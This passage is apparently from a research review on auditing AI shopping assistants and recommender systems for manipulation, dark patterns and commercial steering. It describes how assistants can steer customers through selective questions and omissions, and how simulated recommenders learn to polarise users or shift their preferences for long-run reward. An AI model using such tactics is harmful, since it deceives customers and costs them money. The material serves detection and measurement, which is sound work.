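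Gray and colleagues argue that patterns amplify one another in this way, but they did not measure the effect. They reconstructed the process from screenshots in the complaint and relied on their own expertise. One of them identified the patterns, and all three checked them. They acknowledge that the method takes too much work for surveys of many services.

### A path that leads to a purchase

*Deception by Design* (Purohit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to buying, which is closer to a shop assistant's task. The researchers followed 12 steps on a McDonald's ordering kiosk in Germany, playing a hurried customer who always picks the first prominent option. The kiosk offered a burger, then a meal, a larger meal, side dishes and extras, and finally a donation.

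A customer who wanted only a burger had to decline several offers on separate kiosk screens and could not skip ahead to pay. After the order summary, the kiosk showed more offers and returned the customer to the start page, where a button led to payment. Purohit and colleagues counted the taps needed to accept and to refuse offers, and concluded that refusing became more laborious as the order went on. They studied one kiosk design and one type of customer, and did not measure how much more real customers spent.

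### From screens to turns

The three levels carry over to a conversation fairly directly. A page becomes a message, the series of pages becomes the question path, and the service includes whatever the customer can't see, such as the system prompt and sponsors' payments.

An auditor who read each message in the vacuum cleaner conversation on its own would find nothing wrong. Reading across the turns, the auditor would notice that the question about the sofa favours the motorised brush and the question about the cord rules out every cheaper machine. None of the questions is about the customer's budget, although she mentioned it at the start. At the level of the service, the auditor would want to know that the maker of the recommended product pays the shop.

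The burden on each choice can be counted too. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial services, compares joining with leaving by the number of steps, the number of prompts and the amount of information the user has to supply. A total cost could take the form

cost = a · steps + b · prompts + c · inputs

where a, b and c are weights. The total depends heavily on the weights, and a poor choice can make a manipulative process look almost fair. The paper therefore proposes a rule that needs no weights: leaving must not require more than joining on any of the three counts. If it doesn't, leaving can't cost more in total whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative.

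For a shop assistant, the comparison would be between reaching the sponsored product and reaching a rival that suits the customer equally well. The cat owner reached the $290 machine by answering three questions. To reach the $140 one, she would have had to return to her budget, ask about corded machines and find out that one had a hair attachment. The assistant didn't block any of these steps, but she had to think of them herself, so most of the difference is in the inputs she had to supply.

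This comparison is less conclusive for a conversation than for a cancellation. Someone who clicks "End Membership" has stated her goal, so every unnecessary step works against it. A shopper may not yet know what she wants, and an extra question can help her find out. If the sponsored product is the best match, even a fair assistant should make it the easiest to reach. Counting turns can show that the assistant favours a product, but judging whether it should requires knowing something about the customer's needs.

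### Testing language models for dark patterns

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, made the first large attempt to test language models for dark patterns. They chose six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own company and products
- user retention, or trying to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend
- sycophancy, or bending the truth to reinforce the user's views
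- anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as a person
- harmful generation, such as producing misinformation or advice for criminals
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

The researchers described each category, wrote prompts meant to provoke the behaviour, and had language models generate more in the same style. After review, they had 660 prompts. They sent each prompt once to 14 models and had three of those models judge all 9,240 replies.

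The judges found dark patterns in 48% of replies on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Brand bias averaged 29% and ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The prompts were also designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users would meet it. The judges may also have been biased, since Gemini rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other two judges did.

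Of Kran and colleagues' categories, only brand bias directly concerns what people buy, and it covers the developer's products, not those of a shop's sponsor. They derived the categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell subscriptions. They also could not systematically test chatbots with private system prompts, where a shop would put its sales instructions.

A larger limitation for detecting steering is that each test ends after one reply. Two shop assistants might both begin by asking how important design is to the customer. The honest one then asks about price and durability, while the other stops asking as soon as the sponsored product is ahead. Their first replies are identical, so no judge could tell them apart from those alone. In the earlier two-product example, stopping early this way was enough to raise the sponsored product's share. Newer benchmarks use several turns,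 but they can catch this only if they also score the choice of questions.

### What users recognise

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people perceive dark patterns in chatbots. Their definition covers manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer planned a model's behaviour. They drew on earlier research and reported incidents to derive eleven types of dark pattern in five categories: manipulating beliefs, prolonging use, steering decisions, extracting private data, and obscuring where an answer came from.

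In the study, 34 participants saw one scenario for each type of dark pattern, with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusive questions, overconfidence and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement. A minority accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

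This was a small study of how people reason, so it can't establish how often they miss such patterns. Participants could also compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which a shopper can't do. A relevant question about cat hair resembles ordinary help even more closely than flattery does, so it would presumably be harder to recognise. Shi and colleagues note that small nudges can build up over many turns, but their participants judged written scenarios rather than having long conversations themselves.

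### What the law asks for

Most of the relevant US and EU laws depend on a practice's actual or likely effect on consumers. The table gives simplified versions of the main tests.

| Rule | What an authority has to show | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | The practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | No |
| US ban on unfair practices | It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | No |
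| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general test | It falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions materially | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | No, the design and its effect are enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Partly: the distortion can be an aim or an effect, but "purposefully" also concerns the technique |

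Under US law, an assistant can deceive by omission without telling a lie. If customers believe it is a neutral adviser, concealing the sponsor's payment may be easier to challenge than the assistant's choice of questions. Under the test for unfairness, small losses to many people can amount to substantial injury, so evidence from thousands of conversations could matter.

In the United States, subscriptions are also covered by the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. Compliance therefore depends partly on the design itself. The FTC used the law against Amazon. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the parties settled on the fourth day of the jury trial, so the jury never ruled on the cancellation process.

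Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion to customers. According to the FTC, about 35 million people were affected. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping." A broader FTC rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 (Alston & Bird, 2025).

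Intent still matters in practice. The FTC's complaint accused Amazon's leaders of slowing or rejecting simpler designs because those designs hurt profits. US law also requires actual or implied knowledge for some civil penalties. But a shop whose model learned from sales data which questions to ask, and in what order, may have no record of anyone choosing that sequence.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably the EU law that best fits a shop's AI assistant. One part of its test is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, which resembles the comparison used to measure the steering effect. An auditor who measured a steering effect of 25 percentage points would have direct evidence on that part, but would still have to show that the shop fell short of professional diligence.

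Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so a shop that sells only its own stock falls outside it. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to AI systems of any kind, but only when the harm is serious. Steering someone into a ruinous investment might qualify, but getting them to overpay by $150 for a vacuum cleaner probably would not. According to the act's preamble, the ban can apply even if the provider did not intend the harm, and common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

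On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the act would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product has almost sold out, and that fines under the wider package could reach 6% of a company's global turnover.

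The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so none of this is law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

### What does not carry over to conversations

A web page is much easier to use as evidence than a conversation. The FTC could attach screenshots of Amazon's cancellation pages to its complaint because customers on the same kind of device went through largely the same steps, and Amazon had barely changed those steps in the United States between 2016 and April 2023. Mathur and colleagues could revisit an online shop every four hours to see whether its countdown timer had restarted.

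A chatbot's next question depends on the customer's previous answers, and the model may word it differently each time. If an assistant asks three of ten possible questions and gets one of three answers to each, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 27 = 19,440 possible conversations, even without variation in wording. A transcript therefore proves only what one customer saw, and other customers of the same shop may have seen something quite different.

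Grouping similar text also becomes less useful. Mathur and colleagues could discard 90% of the text they had collected because it was duplicated, but language models can phrase the same question in many ways. Even identical questions can serve different purposes. "Would a cord annoy you?" helps a customer who has no sockets in her hallway, but it steers one who would have accepted a cord to save $150.

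Omissions are also harder to establish. A missing cancel button is easy to notice because customers need it to cancel. But there is no list of questions a shop assistant must ask, and a good assistant skips most possible questions. If the assistant doesn't ask about the budget in one conversation, it may mean only that the assistant had enough information. A pattern would show across conversations if the assistant kept skipping the question when the sponsored product was expensive and asking it when the product was cheap.

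## What research on recommender systems contributes

Unlike a cancellation page, a recommender system adapts to each person, as a shop assistant does. It shows someone a few items, records which one she picks, and uses that to choose the next few. Researchers have therefore asked whether such a system changes what people want, and how an outsider could tell that change from people's own tastes. In simulations, these systems can learn to manipulate their users, but the evidence from real platforms is more mixed.

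### Why a system can gain by changing its users

Suppose a video site rewards its recommender for every click over a month. The recommender can get clicks by finding videos a user already likes, or by changing her tastes so that she is easier to please. A user who clicks on anything about one football club is easier to please than one with broad tastes. If a week of football videos narrows her tastes in this way, the recommender may later gain several times the clicks it lost that week. A recommender rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to give up clicks now for more later.

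Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the title's term for changes a system causes in its own future inputs. For a recommender, this can mean a change in who uses the site or in what they like. Such changes can be useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. They become a problem when a system that is supposed to predict people's tastes improves its score by changing those tastes.

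An incentive can exist without the system learning to act on it, and developers often rely on this by training a system to care only about immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard with a tiny game. At each step, the learner either cooperates or defects, and receives

reward = (1 if it cooperated last time) − (0.5 if it cooperates now) − 0.5

Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. But a learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect, because defecting earns half a point more on that step whatever the learner did before. With ordinary training, learners defected. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. Copies that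 happened to give up immediate reward for more reward later scored better, so the replacement step kept them.

By the same logic, a company could score each of a shopping assistant's replies separately, so that the model isn't rewarded for planning ahead, but then reward planning after all by keeping whichever version of the model sold the most over three months.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which seeing a topic made readers more interested in it. The same selection among copies made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none received the later rewards of its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

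Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed what a strategy for changing users might look like. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Like the steering effect, this definition compares the system with a version of itself with one thing changed.

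In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a maximum chance of 75%, a rule loosely based on research into polarisation.

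With left-wing users, the recommender learned what they liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it showed that user what they already liked.

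Polarising users can increase clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from 30 articles. If she had reached the maximum by halfway, the last 15 articles alone would get about 11. But a simple rule, which recommended articles at random for the first third and then stuck to the source that had done best, got about as many clicks as the learned strategy. The system could have done well without polarising anyone, but it learned to polarise users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

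### Comparing preferences with a safe baseline

An induced preference shift is a change that a system causes in what its users want. People's tastes also change for other reasons, so measuring such a shift requires a comparison. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares users' preferences under the deployed policy (the system's rule for choosing what to show) with the preferences they would have had under a policy judged safe.

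Let u_t be a user's preferences at step t, written as a list of weights, and x_t the item she chooses. Her engagement with the item is u_t · x_t, which multiplies each weight by the item's score on that feature and adds up the results. If π is the deployed policy, the distance from the safe baseline is

D = Σ_t E[u_t(π) · x_t(π) − u_t(safe) · x_t(π)]

Both terms contain the items she chose under π, and only the preferences differ. D is large when users like what they get mainly because the system has changed their preferences. In the earlier two-product example, a customer who has answered two questions about design values product A at 7.12. If the assistant had asked about each attribute once, she would have valued it at 6.33, so her purchase adds about 0.8 to D.

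Someone has to decide which preference changes count as safe, and Carroll and colleagues consider two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. Measured against these, every change is suspect, including one that comes from learning something. The other is the preferences the user would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. Neither baseline covers every harmless change, so a large D is a reason to investigate a policy but doesn't prove that it does harm.

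The table shows their results for simulated users. The last column subtracts the third figure in each row from the first.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by initial preferences | Same items, judged by preferences under random recommendations | D from the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Rewarded over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
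| Long run, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender rewarded for long-term engagement got the most engagement, but with items its users would have disliked if they had been shown random recommendations. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less. To penalise such shifts, Carroll and colleagues added the two baseline scores to the reward, with the same weight as engagement. This removed most of the distance from the baselines and reduced engagement by about 30%.

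Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender as safer than the unpenalised one, but estimated the latter's D at about 3.5 instead of 8.6. An auditor relying on it would have identified the worse system but underestimated the shift by more than half. The method also must assume a rule for how preferences determine choices.

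All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers gave the system a way to change its users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate would be visible. The experiments show that a system can learn to exploit such an opportunity, but not how easily real people's preferences change.

### Ratings that change what people say they like

Experiments with people have found smaller but clear effects. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report a study in which 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. These predictions were made up. Afterwards, everyone rated the episode.

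People's ratings moved towards the rating the system had shown them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. According to *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), which reports three such experiments, the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the system's rating, and it depended on how reliable the system seemed. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review of this work by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports an average effect of about 0.35 stars for each star added to the system's rating. The effect held for television programmes, films, songs and jokes.

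The rating also affects what people will pay. In another set of experiments, participants named their own price for digital songs, and each extra star raised that price by almost 20%, according to the review. The Carlson School of Management, where some of the researchers work, puts the increase at 10% to 15%. The effect remained when people had to hear a sample of the song first, so they were not just using the rating to guess what an unfamiliar song was like.

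Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If the system overrates a film by one star and this raises the viewer's rating by 0.35, the error appears to be only 0.65 stars. A shop that judges its assistant by asking customers whether the recommendation suited them could be misled in the same way.

Lists of top recommendations without ratings caused no discernible bias, so the bias seems to come from the explicit verdict and not from being recommended. Graphical ratings caused less bias than numerical ones, but none of the seven display formats tested removed it completely. An assistant that tells a customer "this one is perfect for you" is also giving a verdict, but these experiments tested ratings, not sentences. Adomavicius and colleagues add that little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day.

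### Platforms that favour their own products

Amazon ranks the products in its shop and also sells its own brands there, so it has a motive to favour those brands. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record the search results a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gave sponsored products.

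Those products were similar only in the ways the researchers could observe. Waldfogel (2024) warns that the data may leave out important characteristics of a platform's own products, so a gap in ranking may not be convincing evidence of bias. The same objection applies to an auditor's finding that an assistant recommends the sponsor's vacuum cleaner more often than similar ones, because the sponsor's might be quieter or break down less often.

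One way around this is to look at sales. If Amazon's product sells less than other products do in the same position, Amazon probably ranked it higher than its appeal to shoppers justified. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) also define bias by results, treating a ranking as biased if it falls short of the highest achievable weighted sum of consumers' and sellers' gains. This definition makes the baseline explicit, but someone must still choose the weights, and that choice could determine whether a ranking counts as biased.

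In a field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*) hid Amazon's own brands from some shoppers, who switched to products that were similar in most observable ways. They did not search harder or shop more at other sites. A platform may therefore be able to redirect many purchases without greatly changing the kind of product people get, at least where close substitutes exist. But the experiment removed the products altogether, so it doesn't measure the effect of ranking them higher.

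### Separating the system's influence from the user's taste

The simplest way to measure a recommender's influence is to count clicks on its recommendations. By this measure, recommenders produce roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why this is probably too high. Someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. In that case, counting clicks credits the recommender with a purchase it only made more convenient.

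Critics of YouTube faced the same problem when they argued that its recommendations drive people towards political extremes. Some people watch increasingly extreme videos, but they might have looked for those videos without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to separate the two explanations.

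The researchers extracted sequences of 120 watched YouTube videos from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. They chose 125 of these histories, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right videos to varying degrees. Only about 1% of the histories belonged to the far-right group, so a random sample would have contained too few.

For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos. At this point YouTube had seen four users with identical tastes. For the next 60 videos, the bots behaved differently:

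| Bot | How it chose the next 60 videos |
|---|---|
| Control | Watched what the real person had watched |
| Up next | Took the top recommendation in the sidebar |
| Random sidebar | Picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | Picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage |

The researchers gave every video a score for partisanship, based on its channel, and calculated

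preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

On average, this difference was positive for all three rules, meaning that bots following the recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the real person had chosen. It would have been negative if recommendations drove people to extremes. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content and small for centrists. Bots that followed the recommendations for longer did not drift further towards extremes, and an extra experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

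In another experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. About 30 videos after the switch, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few after 90 videos.

Some earlier bot audits had seemed to contradict this. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, they found that blindly following recommendations led to ideologically biased recommendations. But those audits had no bot that kept copying a real person's viewing, so they could not show whether that person would have watched equally or more biased videos. Studies that tracked real users found that their consumption of radical videos did not rise on average over time or during a session, and that it matched what they read elsewhere, but these studies had no data on what YouTube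 had recommended.

A shopper who wants to spend $150 on a vacuum cleaner but ends up spending $290 has drifted too, but that alone doesn't show that anyone steered her.

The YouTube study covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to show less borderline content, and its bots watched faster than people do. A more important weakness is that the control bot copied people who had already been using YouTube with its recommendations. If months of recommendations had made someone more partisan, the calculation would count that change as the person's own preference. A bot also has no opinions that a video could change. The study is therefore good evidence about where YouTube's recommendations lead someone with given tastes, but weak evidence about whether they change those tastes.

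For this reason, the study doesn't refute the simulations of user tampering, which are about changing tastes. It does show that a system can behave very differently from what its incentives would plausibly lead us to expect. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the recommender learned to make partisan users more partisan, while YouTube's real recommendations were more moderate than what such users chose to watch. A simulation in which a shop assistant steers 60% of its customers calls for the same caution until someone has tested the result on people.

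### What is different in a conversation

Recommenders learn about people mostly from their clicks. The simulated news recommender needed about a quarter of its 30 recommendations to work out a user's politics, and YouTube's sidebar needed about 30 videos to adjust to new tastes. A shop's AI assistant can ask a customer whether she has a cat and use the answer in its next message. Within a few minutes it can learn enough to steer her, or to serve her well.

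A recommender can put a product first or attach a high rating to it, but an assistant can also argue for it and answer objections. In the book experiment described earlier, arguing for the sponsored book led far more readers to choose it than putting it first did. Arguing also weakens the sales test for self-preferencing. A product that doesn't deserve the top spot on a search page should sell poorly there, but a persuasive assistant can make such a product sell well.

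Choosing a baseline is also harder for an assistant than for a recommender system. Showing random videos is a reasonable substitute for having no recommender, but an assistant that asked random questions would be useless, and almost any sales assistant would look manipulative by comparison. An honest assistant is a better baseline, but people can disagree about what it would ask. In the two-product example, changing only the honest assistant's question moved the steering effect from 30 to 52 percentage points.

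Conversations are faster to audit than video recommendations because they are short. The main YouTube experiment took an estimated 640,000 minutes of viewing, or more than 14 months. An auditor could run thousands of shopping conversations in far less time.

But the auditor couldn't replay what real customers had said. The YouTube bots could ignore the recommendations and open the next video in a person's history, but a customer's recorded messages make sense only as replies to the questions she was asked. If one assistant asks about her cat and the other asks whether $150 is a firm limit, "Yes, one" answers only the first. The comparison needs a person or a language model to act as the customer and answer either question.

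## Measuring steering over a whole conversation

Whoever plays the customer, the auditor can score each of the assistant's replies for manipulation and flag the worst. This can catch a reply that invents a deadline for a discount, but it can miss a large change in the customer's choice that builds up gradually.

### Ten small steps

Suppose each turn of a ten-turn conversation adds 0.2 to the log-odds that a customer will choose the sponsored product. If p is her chance of choosing it, the log-odds are

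ln(p / (1 − p))

A customer with a 20% chance starts at −1.39. After ten turns she is at 0.61, which corresponds to a chance of 65%.

| Turns completed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the sponsored product | 20% | 27% | 36% | 45% | 55% | 65% |

No single turn moves her by more than about 5 percentage points, so an auditor who flags only replies that shift the choice by 10 points would flag nothing. Small steps also take many conversations to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a step from 45% to 50%, the auditor would need about 1,600 conversations with the reply being tested and 1,600 without it. About 20 of each would be enough to detect the difference between 20% and 65%.

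Adding up the scores of single replies can work if each bad reply scores above zero. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which deals with mental health conversations, average scores for single turns closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. This may not hold for commercial steering, because a reply that endangers someone in a crisis often looks bad on its own, while a question about cat hair looks harmless. A judge could reasonably give ten such questions a zero each. Single-reply scores also can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one, as the paper acknowledges.

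Even a whole conversation may be too short to reveal steering. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, warns that single-session tests miss harms that build up through repeated small nudges. An AI shop assistant that remembers its customers could spread the ten steps over a month.

### Five measurements

An auditor can measure five things: the outcome of the conversation, the customer's leaning after each turn, which products drop out, which attributes the assistant asks about, and how informative its questions are. Published studies already use the first two measures. The formulas for the other three are illustrative and don't come from a published benchmark, though they use published ideas.

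The simplest measurement is the final rate of sponsored choice:

F = conversations that end with the sponsored product / all conversations

Salvi and colleagues used this rate in the book experiment. For a shop, the denominator should include customers who buy nothing. If 30 of 100 customers buy the sponsored product, 20 buy another product and 50 buy nothing, F is 30%. Counting only buyers would give 60% and leave out the 50 customers the assistant may have driven away.

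Detecting steering requires comparing F with the rate for an assistant without the commercial goal, because a high rate alone doesn't prove steering. *SmartSalesBench* (2026) tests sales agents on simulated customers, and conversion rates ranged from 24% to 73% across four models with 900 conversations each. The model with the highest rate might have steered its customers or simply understood them better.

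The second measurement is the customer's chance of choosing the sponsored product after each turn. With a simulated customer, the auditor can copy the conversation after turn t, tell the customer in each copy to choose immediately, and let the original continue undisturbed. If k of m copies choose the sponsored product, then

p_t = k / m

The effect of turn t is the change in log-odds:

Δ_t = ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − ln(p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}))

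These changes add up to the total shift over the conversation. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) used a similar method for charity appeals, in which a model assessed a simulated donor's intention ten times after each turn. Ten assessments are enough to tell whether most favour donating, but too few to detect small changes. When p is near 50%, the standard error with ten copies is 16 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 copies. Alternatively, the auditor can use fewer copies of each of many similar conversations and average the results.

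Two studies that track customers in this way found that conversations with different outcomes diverged early. In *SmartSalesBench*, the purchase intentions of buyers and non-buyers diverged at about the fourth turn. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), conversations that ended in acceptance separated from the rest within two or three turns. Both comparisons sort conversations by how they ended, and some customers may have been easier to persuade from the start, so the early differences don't show that the opening questions decide the sale. To measure the effect of an opening question, the auditor would have to change that question and keep the customer the same.

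The third measurement tracks how competing products are ruled out during the conversation. Let n_t be the number of products that fit everything the customer has said by turn t. For each product that drops out, the auditor records which question removed it and whether the customer would have preferred it to the one she was offered. The auditor can be certain of that preference only if the customer is simulated and has known preferences.

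The fourth is coverage of the sponsor's weak points:

C = weak attributes the assistant asks about / all weak attributes

An attribute is weak if the sponsored product does worse on it than a rival. In the earlier two-product example, the sponsored product does worse on price and durability, so an assistant that asks only about design covers 0 of the 2 weak attributes. Li reported a similar count in the experiment on selective questions. Low coverage may not indicate steering if the customer has already given the information.

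The last measurement is the gap between the question the assistant asked, x_t, and the most informative one available:

g_t = max EIG(x) − EIG(x_t)

EIG is the expected information gain defined in the section on questions. If the assistant stops asking, the second term is zero, and the gap is the information it could still have obtained.

The vacuum cleaner conversation shows how these measurements work together. Suppose the shop sells ten machines, and half of all customers would say that $150 is a firm limit, so the answer to the budget question gives 1 bit of information. Half have pets, 80% of pet owners would mention hair on the sofa, and 70% would say a cord annoyed them. These figures are invented, as are the chances of choosing the sponsored product.

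| Assistant's move | Products that still fit | Chance of choosing the sponsored product | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 20% | – |
| Asks about pets | 10 | 24% | 0 bits |
| Asks about hair on the sofa | 6 | 35% | 0.28 bits |
| Asks about the cord | 1 | 60% | 0.12 bits |
| Stops and recommends | 1 | 60% | 1 bit |

The cord question hurts the rivals most, removing five of the six remaining machines, but its information gap is small. The largest gap comes when the assistant stops without asking about the budget. Coverage is also zero, because the assistant never asks about the sponsored machine's two weaknesses, its price and its need for charging.

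A small gap doesn't show that an assistant isn't steering, either. In the earlier running shoe example, the platform always asked the more profitable of two equally informative questions, so its gap would have been zero. And fair assistants will often have some gap, since they may avoid an informative question that is rude or hard to answer.

### Why not ask the customer?

The auditor can't make copies of real shoppers. The auditor could instead ask a shopper after every turn which product she would buy, but asking can change her answer. As described earlier, asking people about their intentions makes them slightly more likely to act on them. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easy actions, which could well include buying something in a chat window. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review of health studies, found effects of only 0.14 standard deviations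 in students and 0.05 in other people.

If half of people would do something anyway, these estimates imply a change of 2 to 10 percentage points. A turn in the ten-step example moves the customer by 3 to 5 points, so measuring could have as much effect as the reply. Someone who has named a product five times may also want to stay consistent.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, accepted this risk to see how opinions change during a conversation. GPT-5 argued with people about claims such as whether social media makes people stupid, and the participants rated their agreement after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped, 44 hardly changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually went partway back. The researchers caution that repeated questions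 can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers steady.

The study suggests that the even steps in the ten-turn calculation are a simplification, although it didn't involve shopping. If shoppers behave similarly, an average of 4 points per turn could include some people who don't move and others who move sharply after the second message. An auditor should look at individual paths as well as the average.

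One way to avoid repeated questions is to interrupt different shoppers at different turns and ask each only once, though this takes many more people. Another is to infer a shopper's leaning from her messages. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) assigns each customer message to a state such as exploring, considering or resisting. This doesn't disturb the conversation, but a shopper who never learned about the $140 machine won't write anything that shows it was left out.

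### CogManip

Most large benchmarks instead use a language model to judge how manipulative a conversation was. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) has 1,000 scenarios, including 200 about consumer advice. In one of these, a shopper can't decide between a new smartwatch and a cheaper one from the previous generation. The other 800 involve emotional support, life planning, public issues and decisions where the rules are unclear.

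Thirteen models each played the assistant for four turns in every scenario, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o then scored all 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, fabrication and excessive flattery. It also rated the user's resistance from 0 (giving in completely) to 1 (keeping an independent judgement).

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than any of the other nine models. All four are among the more capable models tested, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. Consumer advice was one of the three highest-scoring categories, averaging more than 26.5 points and more than five strategies per conversation.

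The strategies also tended to come in a certain order, which a test of single replies could not have shown. Blurred definitions and agreement with the user's mistakes were more common early in the conversation, fabrication and false authority peaked in the middle, and emotional pressure came late.

Yue and colleagues averaged the scores for each model in each category, which gave 65 data points, and found a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance. Much of this correlation could come from the way the test was built, so it may not be strong evidence that the manipulation score measures something that works on users.

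The simulated user had instructions to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the assistant hit one of the user's weaknesses, so the prompt partly created the link between manipulation and lost resistance. GPT-4o also produced both scores in the same reading, and listing eight manipulative strategies first may have biased it toward rating the user as weakened. Averaging 200 conversations into each data point removes much of the noise, so the correlation across individual conversations is probably weaker.

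The assistant's prompt also limits what the scores can show. It gave the model a hidden target, a description of the user's weaknesses, and an instruction never to mention the target. The scores therefore measure how models behave under pressure to steer, not how often an ordinary shop assistant would steer. The main test has no version without a target, so it can't show how much of the behaviour the target caused. By contrast, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) includes matched controls.

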